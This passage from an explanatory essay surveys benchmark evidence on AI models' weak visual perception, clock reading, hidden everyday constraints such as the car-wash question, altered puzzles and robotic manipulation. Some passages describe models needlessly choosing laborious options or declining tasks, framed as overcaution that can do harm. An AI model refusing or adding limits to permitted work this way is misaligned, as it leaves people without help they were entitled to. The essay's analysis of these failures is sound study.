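In the design described above, the language model receives vectors and not a description, which doesn't fit a literal reading of the claim that models first translate the picture into language. A weaker version is more plausible: models do their longer working in words, which are a poor way of keeping track of shapes and places. The evidence for this version is still indirect, because Chen and colleagues inferred it from written reasoning and did not measure what happens inside a model.

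Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 1,400 similar puzzles. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. Three of the four puzzle families improved, but tracking fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. They take this as support for their explanation, reasoning that the training mainly encourages longer written working and that following a line is the hardest of these skills to put into words. But the fall in tracking amounts to about one question, and within that family, metro maps improved by 8 points while connecting lines got worse by 9. The result is therefore weak evidence for anything specific to tracking.

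Another of their tests counts somewhat against the idea that words are the main obstacle. They adapted 280 of the questions for three image generators, which could draw the answer on the picture, for example by tracing the route through a maze. The best generator, Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% overall. All three scored zero on mazes and connecting lines, where drawing ought to help most. These scores can't be compared directly with those in the table because the models and scoring were different.

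### Reading a clock

Reading an analog clock is a useful example because the steps are few and well defined. The reader finds the two hands, tells them apart, extends the short hand to the dial to see where it points, and combines the two positions. At *h* hours and *m* minutes, the minute hand is 6*m* degrees clockwise from the 12, and the hour hand is 30*h* + *m*/2 degrees clockwise from the 12. At 7:45, these angles are 270 and 232.5 degrees. To recover the time, the reader divides 270 by 6 to get 45 minutes, then divides 232.5 by 30 to get 7.75 and rounds down to 7 for the hour.

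Different mistakes in reading a clock produce recognisably different answers. At 7:45, the hour hand is at 7.75, and rounding that to the nearest hour gives 8:45. Swapping the hands gives roughly 9:39. A careful reader could catch the swap, because the hour hand would be well past the 9 at 9:39, but the hand mistaken for it is exactly on the 9.

ClockBench is a benchmark of 180 clocks, some of which show impossible times. Models had to decide whether each clock was valid before reading it. In September 2025, The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported the first results, in which people scored 89.1% and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3%. Grok 4 labeled 63.3% of the clocks invalid, although only 37 of the 180 (about 21%) were.

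People score 90.7% on a later leaderboard from ClockBench's project page, *Clock Bench*, while the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct, scores 39.4%. These results aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's score went from 13.3% to 18.9%. Oddly, models built to reason at length often did worse on this leaderboard. The "Thinking" version of the same Qwen model scored 14.4%, and GPT-5 at high effort scored 11.1%, compared with 32.8% for GPT-5 Chat. On BabyVision, Qwen's Thinking version did better than Instruct, scoring 22.2% compared with 19.5%.

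By April 2026, the best AI score on reading analogue clocks was about 50%. *Technical Performance*, from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives it as 50.6%, and a chapter of HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives it as 50.1%. Both put people at 90.1%. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.4 High. This is a high-effort reasoning model, so long reasoning can't be harmful to clock reading in general.

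Photographs of clocks on the web are biased towards 10:10, because advertisers like to set the hands to that time. Some models seem to have learned this bias. *Lost in Time* (2025) includes sample answers from seven models asked to read a clock showing 12:53. Four answered 10:10 and a fifth answered 10:09.

In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that reads ordinary clocks has learned to measure the hands or just knows what ordinary clocks look like. They gave GPT-4.1 computer-drawn clocks showing 150 random times. Its average error was just under 4 minutes on standard faces, 23 minutes when the dial was distorted like the melting clocks in Salvador Dalí's paintings, and 62 minutes when the dial was normal but the hands were thinner and had arrowheads.

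Arrowheads hurt GPT-4.1's performance more than a melted dial did because the model confused the two hands. It mixed up the altered hands in 45 of the 150 cases, with an average error of 2 hours and 48 minutes in those cases, but never mixed up the standard hands. Fu and colleagues suspect that it had learned to recognise the hands by their thickness. They then drew clocks with only an hour hand and asked the model which of the 60 marks the hand pointed to. The average error was 6.5 degrees for standard hands and 8.1 degrees for altered ones. The marks are 6 degrees apart, so the model could measure a single altered hand nearly as well as a standard one.

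Even in the 99 cases where GPT-4.1 clearly told the altered hands apart, it was off by an average of about 15 minutes, far more than on standard clocks. Confusing the hands therefore explained only part of its error. Fu and colleagues suggest that when a model has difficulty with one part of a picture, it also becomes worse at reading the other parts.

Further training helped GPT-4.1 most with the clocks it already read best. After Fu and colleagues trained it on 300 more examples of each kind of clock, its average error fell to 34 seconds on standard faces, but only to 13 minutes on distorted dials and 48 minutes on clocks with altered hands. They write that a person would have no difficulty with the altered clocks, which is probably true, but they didn't test any people.

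In *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, Fuego (2026) separated the steps further in several thousand trials, settling on two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Fuego is a blogger who wrote the piece with help from Opus 4.7, and the clock tests used only ten different times, but the experiments are well designed for finding which step goes wrong.

Fuego tested whether models can tell where a short pointer would land if it were extended, using a half-circle with letters around the edge and a pointer starting at the centre. When the pointer reached the letters, Opus 4.7 named the right one in all 185 trials. When it covered only half the distance, Opus 4.7 was right in 53% of trials, and its worst answer was a letter at the opposite end of the scale. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 94% to 27%.

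This was only part of the explanation. If it were all of it, the models should have easily read a clock with two long hands, but when Fuego tested this, each got only 29 out of 50. The hands now looked too much alike, and Opus 4.7 read 3:00 as 12:15 every time. Fuego then made the hour hand red and the minute hand blue and told the models which was which. The models rarely swapped the hands after that, and the scores rose to 43 for Sonnet and 38 for Opus.

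Most of the remaining errors came from rounding the hour, such as reading 7:45 as 8:45. Both models could explain the rule correctly when asked. When Fuego added the rule to the question, they stopped making some of these mistakes, but both began to read 1:15 as 12:15 in every trial. Sonnet's overall score fell from 86% to 82% and Opus's rose from 76% to 80%, so the reminder mostly changed which errors the models made.

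These results make it unlikely that cutting the picture into patches is the main problem with large, clear dials. Opus 4.7 could not have got all 185 readings right with the long pointer if the patches had lost the pointer's position. With the short pointer, the model had difficulty working out where the line would go if it continued, a step that might have taken place in the encoder or the language model. The rounding error probably arises later, in the language model, since a sentence of text can correct it without any change to the picture.

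To find out whether the errors arise in the encoder or the language model, a researcher could train a simple program to recover the pointer's angle from the encoder's output vectors. If the program succeeded on pictures that the full model gets wrong, the fault would lie after the encoder. Neither Fuego nor Fu and colleagues ran this experiment.

### How much of the gap is left

The January scores on BabyVision were out of date by July. In a comparison that Moonshot AI published with the release of its Kimi K3 model, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Kimi K3 85.7%. Adults had scored 94.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.2%, up from 14.2% for Opus 4.5 half a year earlier. The comparison is not fully independent, because several Moonshot researchers helped write BabyVision, but two competitors' models scored higher than Moonshot's own.

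The July models could write and run Python code, an ability that Chen and colleagues did not mention giving the January models. With code, a model can crop and enlarge part of a picture, so that a small clock covers many patches instead of a few. It can also measure distances in pixels, or find the other end of a line by colouring in everything connected to the first end. Kimi's results include no BabyVision scores without Python, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the improvement came from code and how much from better vision.

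For some other benchmarks, Kimi reports scores both with and without Python. On ZeroBench, a set of very difficult questions about images, Python raised K3's score from 23% to 41% and Claude Fable 5's from 23% to 46%. The other three models tested gained between 17 and 19 points. A question counted as solved if the model got it right in any of five attempts. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the college-level benchmark, Python added only 2 to 5 points. One would expect this pattern if code mostly helps models inspect and measure images, because it can't supply college knowledge they lack. But Kimi doesn't report what the code did, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from enlarging images and how much from measuring them.

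Kimi also ran PerceptionBench, its own test of basic visual skills, and does not list Python as a tool for it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 59.7%. Kimi reports no human baseline, but the score suggests that the 90% on BabyVision may overstate how well these models see without tools.

Whether scores that a model gets by running code should count depends on what they are used to judge. People use rulers and magnifying glasses too, and someone who needs a gauge read won't care how the model does it. But a product that answers quickly from one look at a photo may not run any code, and then the scores with Python are a poor guide to its reliability.

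Human scores below 100% also complicate these comparisons. On BabyVision's "find the same" questions, adults scored 80%. Some of their errors were probably careless, and others may reflect unclear questions. Either way, a model that scores 90% overall is closer to human performance than its 10-point shortfall suggests. This matters a good deal for Claude Fable 5, which scored within 4 points of the adults, but makes little difference to the January results or to ClockBench, where AI scored 50% and people scored 90%.

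Another objection, that the test pictures are unusual, has some force for clocks. GPT-4.1's average error on plain computer-drawn faces was less than 4 minutes, so a score of 13.3% on ClockBench poorly estimates how often a model will misread a plain kitchen clock. The Decoder mentions an earlier Chinese study in which GPT-4o got 54.8% on dashboards that included clocks and gauges. But real clocks and gauges also come in many styles, and a model that depends on the thickness of the hands will fail on some of them.

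AI models also struggle with everyday pictures. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 as the new state of the art in vision. Roboflow then tested it on 67 tasks made from real-world images, including counting, spatial understanding and finding defects. Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5 for Vision* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's claim "doesn't hold up". Roboflow sells specialised vision software, so it has an interest in the result.

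Kimi's comparison and ClockBench's leaderboard predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, but recent models have been tested on Chartography, which uses specialist charts such as survival curves and contour maps. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 73.4% without tools. Surge AI, which made the test, lists Gemini 4 Argon at 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra at 71% and the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.2% on its *DAYJOB* leaderboard. So chart reading has also improved quickly. But many adults could not read these charts without training, and a good score on them doesn't establish that a model can tell two clock hands apart. The 99.9% that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, doesn't establish this either.

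## Everyday common sense and unstated conditions

Language models also make mistakes on everyday questions that involve no picture. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants about a plan to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, recounts that all four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The short distance is a salient cue, a prominent detail that makes the usual answer more likely. The need to have the car at the car wash is a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that a good answer must meet.

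A few days later, Wunderlich reported a larger test in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. On a single attempt, 11 of the 53 correctly chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five were right all ten times (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4), 15 were right some of the time, and 33 never were. The test came from Opper, which sells access to many AI models. Opper also sells tools for adding context to prompts, which the post recommends as a remedy, but it published the data from every run, so anyone can check the counts.

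Some of the right answers were based on reasons unrelated to the need to take the car. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, chose "drive" the first time, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten runs it gave much the same argument but chose "walk" every time.

Opper also had the data company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the question, with the same two options. Only 71.5% gave the right answer, "drive". Some of the others probably tapped a button without reading carefully, but nobody asked them again, so we can't tell how many.

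Wunderlich compares the average person with GPT-5, which was right in 7 of its 10 runs. GPT-5 gave different answers to the same question, whereas each person answered only once, so the 71.5% of people who answered correctly is little evidence of how consistent each person is. Someone who has understood why the car must come along would presumably say "drive" every time.

### Which unstated facts matter

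In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a closely related difficulty, the frame problem, in programs that reason by formal logic. Such a program might contain the rule that a person who walks to a place is then at that place. The rule doesn't imply that the person's car stays where it was or that the car wash keeps its opening hours, so somebody has to add each of these as a separate statement. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts, the program could need nearly 100,000 statements about things that don't change.

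People now also use the name for the broader question of how a reasoner can tell which unstated facts matter. Jo uses it in this sense, pointing out that the car wash question omits the car's location. The narrow problem also applies, because the answer depends on the fact that walking leaves the car where it was. But that fact is irrelevant if the person is only going to the car wash to buy a gift card.

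A language model learns everyday facts without a programmer writing out 100,000 statements. If asked directly whether a car moves when its owner goes for a walk, it will almost certainly answer correctly. The difficulty is in applying the right fact to a question that doesn't mention it, and in ignoring that fact when it makes no difference.

### How the answer changes with distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly the hidden constraint affects a model's answer. They used seven open models, whose probabilities anyone can inspect. After each question they added the word "Final:" as the start of the model's reply, and then computed the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. Their score is the log-odds of walking:

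*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

A score of zero means the two words are equally probable. At +2.2, "walk" is nine times as probable as "drive", and at −2.4, "drive" is eleven times as probable as "walk". With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models gave "walk" a higher probability than "drive" in all six wordings of the question, with average scores from +2.2 to +13.8.

Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to get coffee. For coffee, the sensible answer changes from walking to driving as the distance grows. For the car wash, it is "drive" at every distance. If the constraint decided the answer, the car wash scores should all be below zero and form a flat line. If the constraint were only one influence among others, the car wash curve should have the same shape as the coffee curve but lie lower:

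*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee, *d*) + *δ*

Here *d* is the distance and *δ* is a roughly constant negative number.

All seven models fit the second pattern. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and *δ* ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. The last two columns of the table give the shortest tested distance at which each model preferred "drive".

| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car wash score at 10 m | Drive for coffee from | Drive to car wash from |
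|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

At 10 metres, having to wash the car lowers Qwen3-32B's score from 8.4 to 4.9, but "walk" is still more than 100 times as probable as "drive". As the distance grows, the preference for walking fades for both errands. It disappears sooner for the car wash, but the model still favours walking to a car wash a kilometre away.

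GPT-OSS-120B preferred "drive" for the car wash at every distance. Its car wash curve sloped like its coffee curve, but it barely favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to make it choose "drive" every time. Li and colleagues conclude that someone who only counted right answers would wrongly credit this model with reasoning about the constraint.

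A flat line is a demanding standard, though. Someone who knows that the car has to come along might still be surer about driving when the car wash is 10 kilometres away than when it is next door. A sloping curve still gives the right answer at every distance if it stays below zero. When Li and colleagues varied the price charged by a shop that couldn't provide the service, or the distance over which someone had to carry a heavy purchase, the curves sloped, but most models still chose correctly at every value. The slope causes wrong answers only when the cue is strong enough to outweigh the constraint, as a distance of 50 metres often is.

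The method also makes the model answer without writing out any reasoning first. GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking to get coffee even at 100 kilometres, which it would be unlikely to recommend in a full reply. GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that did well here, was right in only 1 of 10 runs of Opper's test, where it had to give a reason. The curves are good evidence of what makes a model favour one word over the other, but they don't reliably show how often it will give bad advice.

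### Testing with and without the constraint

A model that always recommends driving will pass the car wash test. To detect this, a tester also has to ask a question where walking is the right answer. Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a benchmark of 100 such pairs. The two versions of each scenario differ by a few words at most. In one pair, the first version involves a couch, which is too heavy to carry and so requires a more laborious option, while the second involves a lamp, which anyone can carry.

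Let *p*A be the probability that a model chooses the laborious option when the constraint applies, and *p*R the probability that it does so when the constraint has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

*S* = *p*A − *p*R

Suppose the laborious option is fetching a van, and we ask a model about each version seven times. If it recommends the van seven times for the couch and once for the lamp, then *S* = 7/7 − 1/7 = 0.86. A second model that always recommends the van gets *S* = 1 − 1 = 0, even though both models score 100% on the couch question alone.

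Five human raters judged each version of a scenario, and Li and colleagues kept the scenario only if at least four of them agreed on the answer. They started with 141 candidates and ended with 100 pairs. In July 2026, they asked each of ten models about every version seven times.

| | *p*A (constraint applies) | *p*R (constraint removed) | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
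| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

All ten models applied constraints that weren't there more often than they missed real ones, so counting only the questions with a constraint overstates every model's accuracy. GPT-5.4 scores 92% on those questions, but 80.5% when the versions with and without the constraint count equally. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint but came fourth because it chose the laborious option in 18% of the cases that didn't require it.

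Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, though for the best of those nine the gap was within the margin of error. The human figure is also too high, because scenarios were kept in the test based on whether the same raters agreed on them, which removed scenarios that confused people.

Selectivity also treats the two mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. Taking a van to move a lamp wastes some time and petrol, but walking to the car wash means the car doesn't get washed. A model that favours the cautious option when in doubt may therefore be giving sensible advice. But this tendency makes it hard to tell whether the model has worked out what the situation requires, and needless caution can do more harm in other settings.

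Even grading can go wrong in this way. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade some of the answers and told it which constraint each scenario was about. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong when the constraint had been removed from the scenario. It made no mistakes on the same material when given only the question, the correct answer and the response.

### The constraints models miss most

Most of the constraints that models miss are like the one in the car wash example, where an object has to be at the destination. On the 16 scenarios of this kind in CORE-100, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to almost 100% for the other kinds, such as a shop being closed or not offering the service. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models said "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

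Li and colleagues' claim that frontier models "have not solved the car-wash problem" is true of only some models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 16 of these scenarios right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 got 96%, but GPT-5.4 got 47% and Llama 4 Scout 28%.

Two broader benchmarks showed the same weakness. Li and colleagues also wrote a less tightly controlled 500-question test, on which 14 models averaged 61.5% on constraints like the one in the car wash question and at least 82% on the other types. In 19 scenarios with three versions each, accuracy rose from 70% with a strong cue (the car wash is right outside the front door) to 84% with a weak one (it is two miles away).

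*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 short questions designed to catch particular mistakes. One asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the problem or call the provider. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3%, and GPT-4o got 39.7%. Questions with a hidden physical constraint were among the hardest, and the models averaged 40% on them. Tang calls the questions trivially easy for humans but didn't test any people, which is a serious gap given the human score of 71.5% on the car wash question.

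BrainBench also suggests that longer reasoning doesn't reliably help. Extended thinking raised the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by only about 3 points each. GPT-5.4 got 27 points better at recognising what people mean by indirect remarks, but 27 points worse at avoiding common misconceptions in physics. Both changes are based on few answers. Each category has five questions, and Tang's totals imply three runs per question (although the text mentions ten), so 27 points is four answers out of 15.

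### Impossible tasks with plenty of numbers

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) looks at tasks that can't work at all, unlike the car wash question, where one of the two options works. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 questions. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand with a funnel, carrying up to 8 kilograms per trip at 8 yuan per trip, and wants to know the number of trips and the total cost. The arithmetic is easy (38 trips and 304 yuan), but the funnel is open at the bottom, so the sand would run out. In other questions, someone plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise their score on an exam whose results came out the day before yesterday, or to pay at a supermarket with amusement park tokens.

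A model passed only if it pointed out the problem and declined to do the pointless planning. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 was second with 45.5%, and eight models passed less than 30% of the time. Scores were lower on questions that contained more irrelevant numbers.

These figures don't measure how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected questions that caused failures. Four strong models took turns attempting each draft. If one noticed the hidden problem, another rewrote the draft to hide it better. Drafts that caused a failure and sounded natural enough went into the benchmark. These four models were also among the 12 that Wu and colleagues later compared, so the selection put them at a particular disadvantage, but two of them, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still performed best.

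SaliTrap has no human baseline either. The sand question reads like a school exercise, including an instruction to ignore the weight of the funnel. People learn at school to accept the premises of such exercises, so quite a few might also calculate 38 trips.

Models often mentioned the problem and then did the task anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1, a Chinese open model, complied 86.2% of the time after recognising the trap, but this figure excludes every answer in which the model recognised the trap and declined. GLM-5.1 declined on 27.1% of all questions, and on another 44.0% it raised the problem early and complied. Including the refusals, it complied in 62% of the cases where it raised the problem early, compared with 20% for Claude Opus 4.7. The grading is also strict, so an answer that warns about the funnel and then works out the trips in case the worker finds a bucket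 could easily count as a failure, although many people would find it helpful.

### Familiar puzzles made trivial

A model can also get a question wrong because it resembles one in its training data. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 97 well-known puzzles from the internet and changed a few words or numbers in each to make the answer obvious.

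In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero, so the difference between them would be zero. That is possible only if two of the counts differ by a multiple of 3 at the start. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

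In the altered version there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings they are all maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it did so by working through remainders after division by 3, as the original puzzle requires, without mentioning the simpler method of pairing them up.

Every model did worse on the easy versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 93.8% to 62.9%, and OpenAI o3's from 87.6% to 74.2%. In 22 of the 97 cases, o1 gave a wrong answer using almost exactly the solution to the original puzzle. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones generally did better.

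Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with a different setting and the same logic to check whether the familiar wording had caused the errors. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever supporters of two different teams meet. All nine models did better on the rewritten versions. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33% to 52%, and o3's from 75% to 80%. The resemblance to a known puzzle therefore caused some of the errors, but GPT-4o still got almost half of the rewritten puzzles wrong.

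### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

If a model gives bad advice because it lacks a fact, supplying the fact should help. If it has the fact but doesn't use it, working through the question differently may help, even without new information. Jo compared the two remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got the car wash question wrong in all 20 attempts when it received no other instructions. When Jo told the model that the user's Honda Civic was parked in the driveway at home, it was right in 6 of 20 attempts. When it had to write down the situation, the task, the action and the result before giving its advice, it was right in 17 of 20.

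The model's answer always matched what it had written under "task". It described the task mainly as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and as getting the person there in the three failures. When Jo replied to the original 20 wrong answers by asking how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 19 cases. That question reveals most of the answer, but a model can only use the hint if it already has the relevant knowledge.

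The experiment covered one model and one question. Jo never included a version in which walking was right, so the written steps might have pushed the model towards driving in general. Li and colleagues tested three similar instructions, including one to break the goal into steps, on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. They also asked models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. This cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53 but hardly changed its score on the questions with a constraint, so scoring only those questions would have hidden the drop.

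Wu and colleagues argue that the models' failures come from suppressed knowledge. They took the cases in which four models had mentioned the problem but complied anyway, removed the story and the numbers, and asked only whether the central claim was physically realistic. The models then answered satisfactorily more than 90% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models had already mentioned the problem in those cases. Wu and colleagues left out the answers that never mentioned it, for which lack of knowledge is a more plausible explanation.

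Another of their experiments does cover such answers. When they instructed GLM-5.1 to check first whether the task was feasible, its rate of outright failure fell from 27.1% to 0.4%, and the share of questions it passed rose from 25.9% to 57.4%. The relevant knowledge was apparently available in nearly all the cases that had been outright failures. But every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would do very well. A fair test would also include feasible tasks, such as one in which the worker has a bucket.

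The evidence suggests that the car wash mistakes come mainly from knowledge the models have but don't use. Sonnet 4.5 could correct itself after one question, and in Opper's test it chose "walk" even after mentioning that an automatic car wash would require driving the car in. Missing facts also can't easily explain why models apply constraints that don't exist. Their knowledge includes the fact that people can carry lamps, but they lack a dependable way of picking out the facts that matter in a given case, which is the frame problem in its broader sense. Some people would call this a gap in knowledge too, but adding more facts doesn't fill it.

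It also matters whether a model writes its reasoning before or after its answer. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, gave the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same four-step instruction and got 100 right answers out of 100. Jo then put the instruction inside the prompt of a real job-interview product, which had more than 60 lines and included an instruction to lead with specifics. The model then got 0 out of 20 right with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. One reply recommended walking before explaining correctly that the car had to be at the car wash, so the reasoning came too late to improve the answer.

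### The newest models

Newer versions have not always done better on the car wash question. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in all ten runs of Opper's test, up from none for Claude Opus 4.5. But OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 got none right, down from seven for GPT-5.

The settings may explain part of this. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay says the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. Opper used each provider's default settings, so a model capable of long reasoning may have answered without it. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right every time, and Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice. Li and colleagues didn't vary the amount of reasoning in their paired tests, so those tests can't show whether more reasoning helps.

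The exact car wash question is now nearly useless as a test, because models can have read about it. On a later page from Opper, one model supports its advice to take the car by citing the published results, including which models had passed. A model that has read about the test can answer it correctly and still make the same mistake on a similar question, such as by advising someone to walk to a garage to have their car's tyres changed.

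Li and colleagues collected their answers in July 2026, before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out. In November, the commentator thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one person's impression, partly based on other users' reactions, and working out what someone wants is a broader skill than spotting a hidden constraint. But it suggests that the problem has persisted as models have improved at mathematics.

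Google DeepMind has a test called Humanity's First Exam that measures whether models get easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the top model, which is not one of Google's, scored 92.4%. This scoring is much harsher than ordinary accuracy, because a model that is right 99% of the time has only about a 90% chance of being right ten times in a row.

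## Moving and handling objects

A robot often has to make many correct movements in a row to finish a job. Folding a shirt might take 20 separate movements. If each one succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the robot will fold about 82% of shirts successfully (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82). If each movement succeeds 95% of the time, that falls to about 36%.

This assumes that a single failed movement ruins the shirt. If the robot instead notices half of its failures and can retry those movements once, each movement succeeds with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.99 ≈ 0.995. The whole job then succeeds about 90% of the time, roughly as often as if the robot made half as many errors and could not retry.

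### The control loop

A robot controls its movements in a loop. Its sensors measure its surroundings and the angles of its joints. Software uses these measurements to estimate, for example, where the shirt's collar is and whether the gripper is holding it. The software then chooses a movement, the motors carry it out, and the sensors measure again so that the next movement can correct any errors. The motor controllers may run hundreds of times a second, while the software that interprets camera images is usually much slower.

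Suppose the gripper is 10 millimetres from the edge it should grasp, and each round of the loop halves the remaining distance. After four rounds it is about 0.6 millimetres away. This works even with imprecise motors, because each new measurement shows how much of the error is left. The loop is much worse at correcting errors of perception. If the software's estimate of the edge's position is off by 5 millimetres, the gripper will settle 5 millimetres from the edge, and the software will detect no remaining error.

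The loop also has to keep up with events. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (November 2026), a survey, includes results from RT-Safe, a test in which eight vision-language models had to complete difficult routes safely. They succeeded 19.8% of the time when the world paused while they worked out what to do, but only 0.7% when it kept moving. Collisions were also twelve times as frequent when the world kept moving.

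### Where shirt folding goes wrong

Six numbers are enough to describe a wooden block's position and orientation, three for each. A shirt can also change shape, so even a crude description that gives the position of each point in a 30 by 30 grid on the cloth needs 900 × 3 = 2,700 numbers.

When a robot takes a shirt out of a laundry basket, most of the shirt is hidden in its own folds, and a visible strip of hem could belong to the front or the back. When the gripper grasps the cloth, it blocks the camera's view of the spot it is touching, so the robot can't see whether it has picked up one layer or two, a difference a person can feel.

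To choose a movement, the robot has to predict how the cloth will respond. Il Post's *Una cosa che i robot proprio non sanno fare* explains that the response depends on the garment and the fabric, and that people draw on long experience of how different fabrics fold. David Held, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, told Knowable Magazine that the difficulty lies more in the many folds that can form than in the cloth itself.

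Friction is also unknown until something slips. To hold up an object of weight *W* between two fingers, a robot has to press with each finger with a force of at least *W*/(2*μ*), where *μ* measures how well the surfaces grip. A 200-gram shirt weighs about 2 newtons, so each finger needs 2 newtons of force if *μ* is 0.5 and 5 newtons if it is 0.2. Cotton is hard to damage, so the robot could squeeze harder to keep the shirt from slipping, but a tighter grip doesn't help it pull the top layer without dragging the bottom one along. That depends on the friction between the layers.

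Small errors carry over from one fold to the next. If the robot folds a sleeve in at a slight angle, the next fold starts from a crooked edge. According to Il Post, research robots usually find a set point on the cloth and then make a fixed movement, and the fold often comes out badly because the cloth deforms unexpectedly. A method called AdaFold divides each fold into many small movements so that the robot can adjust as the cloth changes shape.

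### Demonstrations, simulation and video

Many current robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction like a vision-language model does, but outputs movements. Developers train it mainly by imitation, using recorded demonstrations that pair the camera images at each moment with the robot's next movement. The model learns to predict that movement, much as a language model learns to predict the next token.

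Skilled demonstrators make few mistakes, so recordings of them contain few examples of recovering from one. This is a problem for imitation on long tasks, because a robot that drifts slightly off course enters a situation its training hardly covers, where it is likely to make a larger mistake.

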